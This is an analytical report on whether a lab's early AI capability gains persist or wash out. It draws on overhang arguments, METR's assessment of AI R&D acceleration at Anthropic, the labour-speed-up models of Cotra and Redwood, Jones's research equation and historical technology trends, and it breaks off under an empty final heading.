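Christiano's half-year is a guess about a middle case. A commenter under Conjecture's post, who had joined OpenAI but was sceptical of this reasoning, described the extreme case, in which using up an overhang would not make AGI arrive any sooner. Suppose everyone knows for certain that AGI is six years away, and someone presses a button that instantly completes three years of research. Nobody then does any capabilities research for three years, after which work resumes exactly as it would have without the button.

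On the first day the frontier is three years ahead of the old path. The old path catches up by the end of the third year, and AGI still arrives in year six, so the persistence share is 0. But people get up to three extra years to study the more advanced systems and prepare for what comes next.

For a real overhang to work like this, it must be almost certain that someone would have closed it before AI reached the dangerous level. Otherwise, closing it adds something that the old path never had. Closing it early must also have no effect on later capabilities, which the commenter split into three requirements. Impressive demonstrations must not lead anyone to invest more or sooner. Having the better systems for longer must not give anyone extra insights. And the overhang must not be the only remaining obstacle to AGI, because closing it would then produce AGI immediately.

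The easiest of these to accept is that someone would almost certainly close the overhang, at least when the methods are cheap and fairly obvious. Christiano said he never doubted that someone would develop RLHF, and he thinks labs catch up on such neglected methods especially quickly because they need no long preparation. It is harder to be as sure that someone would have pursued an entire approach, such as betting on ever larger language models.

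The investment requirement clearly isn't met. ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and labs invested heavily in reasoning models after o1. Christiano accepts that such effects exist, though he thought the release of ChatGPT had brought later AI forward by only one to four weeks.

People may learn whether an overhang is the last obstacle only by closing the overhang. Christiano considered the possibility that the models of 2023 could already transform the world if someone designed the right agent around them. He said this would strengthen his view, because the most important thing would then be to notice the overhang and stop building larger models. That may be a good argument about safety, but in that case better agents would bring the dangerous level forward by all of the time gained.

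The pause is also unrealistic, since competing labs don't stop work for years after a success. The commenter concluded that anyone unsure of these conditions should not try to close an overhang. The commenter later made the weaker claim that the benefits of closing one are usually much smaller than the time lost, and admitted that this rested partly on personal assumptions.

The remaining requirement is that nobody learns anything useful from having better systems early. Christiano's own defence of RLHF makes this hard to believe. He thought developing the method early was valuable because researchers could then start on the next problem, and because harder alignment problems are difficult to study until someone has put the basic solutions into practice. Capabilities researchers benefit from an early start in the same way. They benefit more now that labs use their best models to help build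 the next ones, since a better model that arrives early can start that work early.

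## The case that AI-run research makes early gains last

The argument for wash-out largely depends on the assumption that people do the research, so a lab that jumps ahead faces harder problems with much the same staff as before. When AI systems do more of the work, improving the models also improves the workforce. A lab that reaches July's level of capability in January also gets July's AI researchers six months early, and they can start on the next model immediately. People who hold the third view think the old trend reflected slow growth in staff and chips, and that it applies less as models take over the staff's work.

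Some of this has already happened. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day into the company's software as in 2024, because Claude, the company's AI model, wrote much of it. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

### Pulling away from rivals

If a lab researches faster because it is ahead, its lead should keep growing. But a growing lead doesn't necessarily mean that the dangerous level will come earlier and earlier.

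Suppose a lab's capability takes a year to double at first, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before because better AI is doing the research. Lab A starts six months before Lab B, and neither learns from the other. After a year, A is 1.4 times as capable as B. Ten and a half months later, A is nearly five times as capable. But B reaches every level exactly six months after A. If B would otherwise have been the first to reach the dangerous level, A has brought that level forward by six months. The persistence share is then 1, and explosive growth alone doesn't raise it further.

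AI labour affects whether early gains last because it makes a research input depend on how capable the models are instead of on the date. If a better model arrives early, the better AI researchers it provides arrive early too.

The size of the effect probably differs between labs. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a set of best guesses from April, put the speed-up in engineering at about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic, with Anthropic somewhat ahead and Google DeepMind well behind both. It also suggested that most of Google DeepMind's staff might be using Anthropic's models under a deal over computing power. In that case, the lab with the best AI models for research would also be speeding up a rival's work, and the gap between them would widen less.

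### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of this feedback is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models.

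METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's internal capability index, AECI. Scores on it have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

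Other ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. (Whether Anthropic was partly repeating, a year late, a speed-up that OpenAI had already had is a separate dispute.)

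Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out. The difference matters because a jump might not happen again, whereas we would expect a faster pace if better models were speeding up the work on their successors.

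A steeper slope could also have causes other than AI. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, without people, to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at the company told METR of "signs of life" in that direction.

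Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the most useful information for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

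Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are quite unsure how to read it.

Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. The company's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. This agreement is only mildly reassuring because both estimates relied on Anthropic's data.

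### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's work, and Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Her calculation begins with the fact that labs also make progress by using more training compute. If growth in training compute continues at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose compute used to provide a third of progress and methods the other two thirds. For the total to double, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast as before:

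(2 − 1/3) ÷ 2/3 = 2.5

If compute provided half, the answer is 3. Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, which gives a simple formula:

pace of research = √(labour × compute for experiments)

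If the compute for experiments stays the same, research speed rises only with the square root of labour productivity. AI therefore has to make labour four to nine times as productive for research to go two to three times as fast.

That would be enough to double the pace at first, but not to sustain it. Each improvement in methods tends to take more work than the last. In the past, labs made up for this by hiring steadily and buying more chips. But a lab that moves twice as fast uses up the easy improvements twice as fast, so the old rate of hiring is no longer enough. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the speed-up of labour may need to be about tenfold after several months of faster progress, though she says it could be substantially more or less. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

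In the speed-up Cotra describes, each researcher would in effect have ten days for every day that passes outside the company. This is more useful than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done in an hour as one person. If better AI keeps speeding up the work that produces better AI, Cotra says, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

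Her point about rising difficulty bears on the borrowing argument. A lab that jumps ahead meets harder problems sooner, but its more advanced models also give it better AI researchers to work on them. Whether those researchers make up for the added difficulty depends on how much each generation of models adds to research.

### What a labour speed-up buys

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the reverse calculation in April 2026. Anthropic had published a staff survey suggesting that Mythos Preview made employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks how much faster AI would progress if that were literally true. It uses two formulas:

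pace of research = labour^0.55 × compute for experiments^0.45

overall pace = 2/3 × pace of research + 1/3

The final third of progress comes from larger training runs, which AI labour leaves unchanged. If employees work four times as fast, research becomes about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. The table applies the same formulas to other estimates of the labour speed-up, with compute for experiments held fixed.

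| Labour speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Pace of research | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood Research's guess for April 2026 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | Kwa (2026), from code output | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, taken literally | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | Needed to double the overall pace | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | Cotra's estimate for November 2026 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The last row exceeds Cotra's doubling because Redwood's formulas leave out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Otherwise, the two calculations agree quite well, since Redwood needs 5.3 for a doubling, which is within Cotra's initial range of 4 to 9. In April, Redwood doubted that the labour speed-up was anywhere near 4. But if AI accounts for 80 percent of the doubling that METR later estimated, Redwood's formulas give a speed-up of about 4.2, even before allowing for rising difficulty.

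Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated the labour speed-up in July from the eightfold increase in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the standard formula gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Assuming that code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other hardly changes the result. It falls to about 2 if AI uses nearly twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, and further if much of the code is barely useful. Kwa settled on about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. His estimate is lower than Cotra's tenfold figure partly because models improved between July and November, and partly because he counted only the help with code.

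The weights in Redwood's first formula are uncertain too. Redwood considers it somewhat plausible that labour has a weight of 0.7 and compute 0.3, or the reverse. Doubling overall progress would take a labour speed-up of under 4x in the first case and about 21x in the second. Anthropic had claimed that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, or about 40x if its survey's figure meant what it seemed to. Redwood was very sceptical of that claim and asked the company to publish its reasoning.

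### Chips still arrive by the calendar

The second view still has some force because experiments need compute. In the example, the lab that reaches July's level in January has July's AI researchers but only January's chips. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, so in January the lab has about 58 percent of the chips it would have had in July. With a weight of 0.45 for compute, its research on the next step goes about 22 percent more slowly than it would have from the same level in July. The lab is still ahead of the old path, but it loses part of its six-month lead along the way.

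AI researchers also run on chips. A lab with a better model but no more computing power can run only a limited number of copies, and those copies use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Better methods can reduce the computing power each copy needs. The size of the AI workforce therefore still depends on the date, though less than the number of chips does.

Sceptics of a runaway loop give further reasons to expect a weaker effect. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, the futurist and technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but argues that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. His reasons include steeply rising costs, real research being harder than benchmarks suggest, and the possibility that labs need better AI just to keep up the pace. He also found no sign of acceleration,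 but that part of his case now looks weak, at least for Anthropic, given the assessment METR published less than six weeks later.

The rest of Naam's case is stronger. Cotra agrees with him that labs need ever better AI to keep up the pace. They disagree about whether each new model helps research enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, and most of the evidence that might have settled this is redacted. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam also questions whether large groups of AI agents working side by side would bring dramatic gains. Redwood similarly warns that adding workers helps much less than making the existing ones faster.

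*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points to another limit, the time it takes for a better AI model to do research and for that research to lead to the next model. Capability can approach infinity at a fixed date, as it does in some mathematical models, only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Even if it doesn't, growth could still be faster than exponential.

An early gain can still persist in full without an explosion. But the weaker the feedback, the longer labs depend on new staff and new chips, and the more time there is for the gain to shrink.

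### What each side expects of 2027

Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence by about November 2027. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended a trend in Anthropic's data. If that trend continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations rely on short, recent trends, so their dates could easily be wrong by a year or more.

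Before METR's assessment, Redwood Research expected much slower AI progress. Its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6 percent. In April 2026, Redwood's median forecast was about four years until AI could take over a lab's coding and five until it could match people at AI research. Redwood said those medians would tentatively fall to about 1.3 and 2.5 years, or roughly August 2027 and autumn 2028, if it came to believe in a real fourfold speed-up of labour, which is about what METR's figures suggest.

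Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden explosion any time soon. He gives no date and says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) similarly predicted in March a year or more of rapid progress, with real self-improvement but no fast take-off.

Everyone cited here expects fast progress in 2027, so another year of impressive models won't show who is right. Repeating METR's measurement at the end of that year would be more informative. If the loop is compounding as Cotra fears, Anthropic's pace should by then be well over twice its old pace. If Naam is right, Anthropic may need all the extra help from AI just to stay near its present pace.

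The forecasts also imply different amounts of wash-out. If AI can do nearly all of a lab's research by the end of 2027, the supply of chips will have roughly tripled by then, and much of a six-month gain made today could remain. If AI doesn't reach that point until 2031, the gain has five years to erode.

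## How much of a gain is left by a later date

A gain shrinks over time because research speeds up. By 2031, labs will probably have far more chips and AI labour than today, and may do in a few weeks what now takes them six months. If so, a lab that gets six months' work done ahead of schedule today brings the dangerous level forward by only those few weeks, because the field would have needed only that long to do the same work later. Economists have a standard equation for research that can be used to estimate the size of this effect.

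### The standard equation for research

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how productivity grows. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. With R standing for research effort, it reads:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

A is the level of the technology, here algorithmic efficiency. The left side is A's growth rate, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

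The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41 percent. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort produces exponential growth. If β is above 0, growth from constant effort slows over time, so the field has to keep expanding to maintain its pace.

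*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) concludes that β is above 0 in nearly every area it examines. In its best-known example, chip makers have doubled the density of computer chips at a regular pace, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

### From work saved to months gained

The derivation that follows is this report's own, though it needs little beyond that equation. A slightly more general form is

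dA/dt = R(t)^λ × h(A)

Here h(A) stands for everything that depends on the level already reached, including how hard the next improvement is. Jones's equation is the case where h(A) = θ × A^(1−β). Dividing by h(A) puts everything about the technology on one side and everything about effort on the other:

dA / h(A) = R(t)^λ × dt

Erdil and colleagues take the same step when they solve Jones's equation. Adding up the left side from today's level to the dangerous level gives the amount of work between the two, which is fixed no matter who does it or when. The right side gives the pace, so R(t)^λ is the amount of work the field completes per month at date t.

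Suppose a lab's discovery at date t₀ saves τ months of work. At the pace of that time, it has saved τ × R(t₀)^λ units. The field still has to do the rest, so it finishes early by however long the saved units would have taken at the end, when it works at the pace R(T)^λ. T is the arrival date of the dangerous level. Dividing the saved work by the final pace gives

months still gained at T ≈ τ × (R(t₀) / R(T))^λ

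The factor after τ is the persistence share. Similarly, if a road crew gets two weeks ahead at the start of a job and later doubles in size, the job finishes only one week early, because the larger crew would have done that work in a week.

The result no longer contains β, the difficulty of finding improvements. This is consistent with the borrowing argument, in which a lab that jumps ahead faces harder problems sooner. When progress is steady, effort grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, so R^λ grows at the same rate as A^β, and the share can also be written as (A(t₀)/A(T))^β. An estimate that subtracts something for rising difficulty and again for growing effort therefore counts the same erosion twice.

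### Only calendar-driven growth erodes the gain

Research effort has calendar-driven and capability-driven parts. Suppose they multiply:

R = c(t) × k(A)

The factor c(t) is the calendar-driven part, such as chip factories already under construction, and k(A) is the capability-driven part, such as AI labour. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c(t)^λ × [k(A)^λ × h(A)]

Everything in the square brackets depends only on A, so it moves to the left side along with h(A). The result is the same as before, with c in place of R:

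months still gained at T ≈ τ × (c(t₀) / c(T))^λ

Capability-driven effort doesn't reduce the gain, because that effort arrives early too. If c never grows, the share of the gain that is left is 1. This matches the case for a permanent shift, where the pace of progress depends only on the level already reached.

Suppose the gain is six months, a dangerous level is three years away, research effort triples every year, and λ = 0.5. Over three years, effort grows 27-fold, and the square root of 27 is about 5.2. If all of that growth is calendar-driven, the field works 5.2 times as fast at the end, and about 1.2 of the six months remain. If half of the growth is calendar-driven (in logarithms, so that c and k each grow 5.2-fold), the calendar-driven part speeds up the work only 2.3-fold, and about 2.6 months remain. If none of the growth is calendar-driven, all six months remain.

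The table gives the months left from a six-month gain for other waiting times, with the same assumptions about effort and λ.

| Years until the dangerous level | All growth calendar-driven | Half calendar-driven | None calendar-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 6 |

If all growth is calendar-driven, half of any gain disappears about every 15 months. If only half of growth is calendar-driven, losing half the gain takes about 30 months. The formula is an approximation for small gains, and a six-month gain is not very small. For the three-year case, the formula gives 1.2 months. An exact calculation gives 1.0 months if the three years start when the lab would otherwise have reached its new level, or 1.4 months if they start when it actually does.

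The share of a gain that is left by a later date doesn't depend on whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve once it does AI research, gave an example in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. One AI system takes three months to write three research papers, which double the number of copies that a fixed set of chips can run. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish it in two months and progress speeds up; if it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. In both cases, starting the first copy three months early makes every later doubling come three months early, because nothing in the example depends on the date.

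The analysis above applies to a one-off gain, such as a discovery, but not to a lab that permanently adds to the field's effort. Suppose a lab raises total effort by 10 percent from now on, and the rest of the field triples its effort every year regardless. The field then always has the effort it would otherwise have had about a month later. AI therefore reaches later levels sooner, by almost nothing at first and by close to a month eventually, and this gain does not wash out.

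### How well do researchers know these numbers?

The example's value of 0.5 for λ is only a plausible middle value. If all growth is calendar-driven, a λ of 0.25 would leave a gain of 2.6 months after three years, and a λ of 0.75 would leave half a month. Two meta-analyses that Erdil and colleagues cite, of many estimates from across the economy, found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort and only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows. That suggests a λ clearly below 1, but it doesn't give a figure for AI.

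Economists often estimate the ratio of the two exponents instead, which they call the returns to research:

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

This needs very little data, but it works best when both rates have been steady for a long time. Even a national economy may not meet that condition. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, argues that rising education and research intensity suggest the American economy is far from its steady state. AI research has changed much faster.

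For AI, Davidson's talk described Epoch AI's analysis of image-recognition programs. Each time efficiency doubled, the next doubling took slightly less than twice as much effort, which puts r just above 1. Davidson called the data very noisy and warned that the result might not carry over to other kinds of AI.

People care about r mainly because it determines whether AI that improves itself on a fixed set of chips would speed up (r above 1) or slow down (r below 1). But r doesn't determine the persistence share. For example, r is 1 whether both exponents are 0.5 or both are 0.25, but when all growth is calendar-driven, 1.2 of the six months are left in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

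Measuring λ on its own is harder. Erdil and colleagues report that in practice, there may be no measure of research effort that fits the data significantly better than assuming λ = 0. If λ really were 0, extra research effort would do nothing and every gain would last in full. It is much more likely that the data are too poor to show the effect.

Part of the problem is deciding what to count as effort. For chess programs, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one. Either count may also miss the growing compute used for experiments, as well as ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. If a method arrives from another field at a time that doesn't depend on AI labs, it works like a calendar-driven input, so c can grow even when every AI lab has a fixed budget.

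Christiano guesses that if GPT-3 had arrived ten years early, about half of that head start would have gone by the time the field reached its 2023 level. If progress between 2010 and 2023 followed the equation, his guess implies that the calendar-driven part of the field's pace (c to the power λ) grew by about 15 percent a year, compared with 73 percent in the example where all growth is calendar-driven. The lower figure fits his view that an early GPT-3 would have brought larger budgets forward, which makes much of the growth capability-driven. Effort may also have grown more slowly in those years than the example assumes. The comparison is rough because it relies on one person's guess about a hypothetical history.

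### Algorithms are only part of progress

The equation describes algorithmic efficiency, but labs also make progress by training with more compute. So a lab with methods six months ahead but training runs no larger than anyone else's is less than six months ahead overall.

To illustrate, suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Together they grow twelvefold. Six months of progress in efficiency is a factor of about 1.7, and at a twelvefold yearly pace the field covers that factor in about 2.7 months:

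6 × ln 3 / (ln 4 + ln 3) ≈ 2.7

These growth rates are illustrative, but they are close to the Epoch AI estimates that Davidson quoted in 2023, which had training compute growing about fourfold a year and efficiency about 2.5-fold. At those rates, the six months would be worth 2.4 months.

In more recent figures, algorithms account for a larger share of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours that efficiency is now growing tenfold a year. If that is right, and compute is tripling every year as Kwa says, a six-month lead in algorithms is worth about four months of overall progress. Cotra assumes that methods supplied between half and two thirds of progress in the past, which would make the same lead worth three to four months.

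Such efficiency figures may be somewhat too high, because many methods help more in larger training runs. In an example with made-up numbers, Davidson imagines a company that trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with three times as many. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company tried its new methods at the 2025 scale, they might cut the operations needed by only a factor of 2.5. The rest of the apparent gain came from the larger training run.

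Davidson thinks the distortion is small if companies measure efficiency every few months, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check this. If the distortion turned out to be large, some of what now counts as algorithmic progress would depend on the supply of chips, and so partly on the date.

Converting algorithmic months into overall months doesn't change the persistence share. In the all-calendar example, a lab that is six months ahead in its methods is 2.7 months ahead overall, and half a month of that overall lead is left after three years. The share is 0.19 on either measure. Mixing the measures, by comparing six months of algorithmic lead today with half a month of overall lead later, would give a share of about 0.09 and make wash-out look more than twice as severe as it is.

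### What the model leaves out

In practice, calendar-driven and capability-driven inputs are harder to separate. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so part of the growth in AI labour belongs in the calendar-driven term, c(t). Treating all of that growth as capability-driven would overstate how much of the gain lasts.

Delays have a similar effect. A better coding model can help with research almost immediately, but the extra sales it brings may pay for chips that the lab can't install for another two years. If the later date is three years away, those chips would help only in the last year. A slow capability-driven input therefore behaves like a calendar-driven one for much of that period.

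The model also treats progress as smooth and the field as a single group, so it leaves out cases where the next step has to wait for a particular data centre. It assumes that the lab's discovery saves work somebody would otherwise have had to do before AI reached the dangerous level. Six months spent perfecting a method the field later abandons would not save any of that work.

Finally, a demonstration can lead governments and investors to change the schedule itself. The formula takes c(t) as given, so such changes have to be added separately.

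### Do early gains last in other technologies?

Other technologies have longer records, which offer a partial check. Suppose the price of solar panels falls by 10 percent a year, and one year a new process takes off a further 10 percent. The price is then about a year ahead of its old path. A decade later, it might still be a year ahead, or it might have returned to that path.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare these two possibilities, using a pair of models much like those in the unpublished AI Impacts comparison. If y is the logarithm of the cost and μ is its average yearly change, a trend that pulls progress back looks like this:

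y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

The random shock e(t) affects the cost in one year only. By the next year it has gone, so the persistence share is 0. The alternative is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here each year's cost starts from the previous year's cost, so a shock n(t) carries over into every later year. The share of the gain that remains is 1.

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, plastics and beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly been getting cheaper. For many past dates, they used the previous five yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then checked the 6,391 forecasts against the actual costs. On average, forecasts based on the random walk were more accurate than those based on the fixed trend, especially over short periods.

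They also found that a shock in one year tends to continue into the next. For transistors, they estimate that 19 percent of a shock repeats the following year, so the lasting effect is larger than the initial effect. But for hard disks, 15 percent of a shock reverses. Some of the apparent continuation may come from averaging costs over a year, which can make a random walk look as though its shocks continue.

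This is evidence against rapid wash-out, but it doesn't mean that gains in AI will last. Many of the records cover only 15 or 20 years, and Farmer and Lafond say that most are too short for the standard tests of whether shocks are permanent. The number of researchers needed to double chip density rose 18-fold over about 45 years, or 6 to 7 percent a year. In this section's model, with λ = 0.5, an early gain would take more than 20 years to shrink by half even if all of that growth were calendar-driven. In records this short, erosion that slow looks much like a random walk. In AI, where effort may triple in a year, the same process could remove half of the gain in 15 months.

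The shocks in these records also include anything that changed a product's cost, such as the price of oil. A lasting fall in cost after a discovery doesn't show when someone else would have made the discovery.

### What the Second World War revealed about experience and time

Costs tend to fall as manufacturers produce more, a pattern known as Wright's law or the experience curve. Lower prices attract more buyers, which leads to more production and more experience. This is much like a capability-driven input, because an early improvement brings the next one forward. But costs may also fall with time, through general advances that don't depend on how much of a product has been made.

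In peacetime, the effects of experience and time are hard to separate. Production usually grows exponentially, so the logarithm of total past production rises almost linearly with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that forecasts based on experience are only slightly better than forecasts based on the date. When one is badly wrong, the other usually is too, and in the same direction.

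*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) avoids this problem by using American records from the Second World War, when military needs, not prices, determined most of the demand. Production rose sharply and then fell. Ford started building its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut production drastically by the following spring. The labour needed for each car fell throughout.

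Lafond and colleagues conclude from three sets of records that time and experience mattered roughly equally. In monthly data on the labour needed to build ships, aircraft and vehicles, the passage of time explained about 33 percent of the fall, and experience explained the rest. Time explained about 60 percent of the fall in unit costs for more than 500 military products, and 54 percent of the fall in contract prices.

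That conclusion holds up reasonably well. Different assumptions about how much experience manufacturers had before the war often give time a larger role, but no plausible assumption raises its share above about 70 percent. The contract prices are the weakest part of the evidence. When the team gave each category of goods its own time trend, the effect of experience in those data disappeared. They also had no monthly figures on research spending, so some of what they attribute to time or experience may have come from research. Ilzetzki's later study of wartime aircraft factories supports the idea that demand itself raised productivity. The gains came mostly in plants that were short of capacity, which responded by improving methods, outsourcing work and reducing absenteeism.

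The wartime figures divide up the fall in costs, whereas the table divides up the growth in research effort, so the figures don't show that AI belongs in the middle column, where half of the growth is calendar-driven. An early gain in experience can also fade. If a factory that has built 1,000 aircraft builds another 1,000 ahead of schedule, it doubles its experience and, by the wartime labour estimates, cuts the labour per aircraft by about 14 percent. By the time the factory would have built 10,000 anyway, the extra 1,000 reduce the labour per aircraft by only about 2 percent. The gain would last longer if the lower cost brought in more orders, but during the war demand didn't depend much on cost. The study makes it hard to believe that progress depends entirely on the calendar or entirely on experience, but it doesn't provide a persistence share for AI.

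### What happened after sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) provides another test of the borrowing argument. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equalled. Ten events clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so such events must be rarer in technology generally.

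In several cases, progress sped up after the jump. The record temperature at which a material can superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987, a new ceramic superconductor put the record 140 years ahead of its trend, and progress afterwards averaged 5.7 degrees a year. Growth in the airspeed record rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year with the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that set a record in 1956. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43.

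None of these trends fell back to its old path soon afterwards, which doesn't fit the simple idea that a jump borrows from later progress. But the jump may not have caused the faster progress. Scientists had found a related superconductor in 1986, which had already drawn attention to this family of materials. If the 1987 discovery had come a year later, the record might have followed much the same path from then on. A jump of 140 years measures the distance from the old trend, and is a poor guide to how long someone else would have taken to make the same discovery.

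Ship size fits the borrowing story better. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, was several times heavier than any earlier ship. It lost money, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. AI Impacts calculates that it was about 400 years ahead of the trend in warship size, assuming exponential growth. If that trend was instead accelerating towards infinite size, as one curve that fits the data implies, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead. The measured size of a jump can thus depend heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier points, which is also a problem for estimates of how early GPT-3 was.

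The *Great Eastern*'s builders mostly spent more to make a ship larger than the market needed, and others had little reason to build on their work until demand grew. The new superconductor gave other researchers a family of materials to explore. GPT-3 resembled both in part. Rivals would eventually have paid for a training run of that size as chips got cheaper, but GPT-3 also persuaded them to pursue large language models, and that part of the gain is less likely to have disappeared once they could afford such a run.

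## How fast rivals catch up, and what that removes

When rivals match a new model within a few months, the leader's head start made little difference only if they would have got there without the leader. People often draw that conclusion from the fast catch-up alone. But if the rivals copied the leader, the frontier still moved earlier than it otherwise would have, even though the leader has lost its lead. Inferring that the frontier was about to move anyway requires a rival that got there independently.

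### When a short lag limits the gain

Suppose Lab A reaches a new level in January and Lab B matches it in April. If B learned nothing from A, it would have reached that level in April without A, so A moved the frontier forward by at most three months. The gain may be smaller, because without A some other lab might have got there before B.

Now suppose B copied A's method, which saved it eight months of work. Alone, B would have needed until December, so the three-month lag badly understates what A did. But suppose also that Lab C, which learned nothing from A, reaches the level in June. Without A, C would have been first, and the frontier would have passed the level five months later than it did. In general:

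months gained = the smallest value, among all rivals, of (lag + months saved thanks to the leader)

The sum is 3 + 8 = 11 for B and 5 + 0 = 5 for C, so the gain is the smaller sum, five months. C's lag is more useful here, although B caught up sooner. The months saved can also be negative. If A slowed B down by hiring its best researchers or buying chips it wanted, B's lag overstates A's contribution.

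Labs are only partly independent of each other, since every major lab builds on Google's transformer and several hurried to release chatbots only after ChatGPT. If a rival independently matches A in April, that limits how much A's latest step can have added, but not how much A has contributed over the years. It also limits only the present gain, and the effect on when AI reaches the dangerous level depends on how much of that gain persists. If A gained at most three months and half of that persists, the dangerous level arrives at most six weeks early.

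### How far behind the followers are

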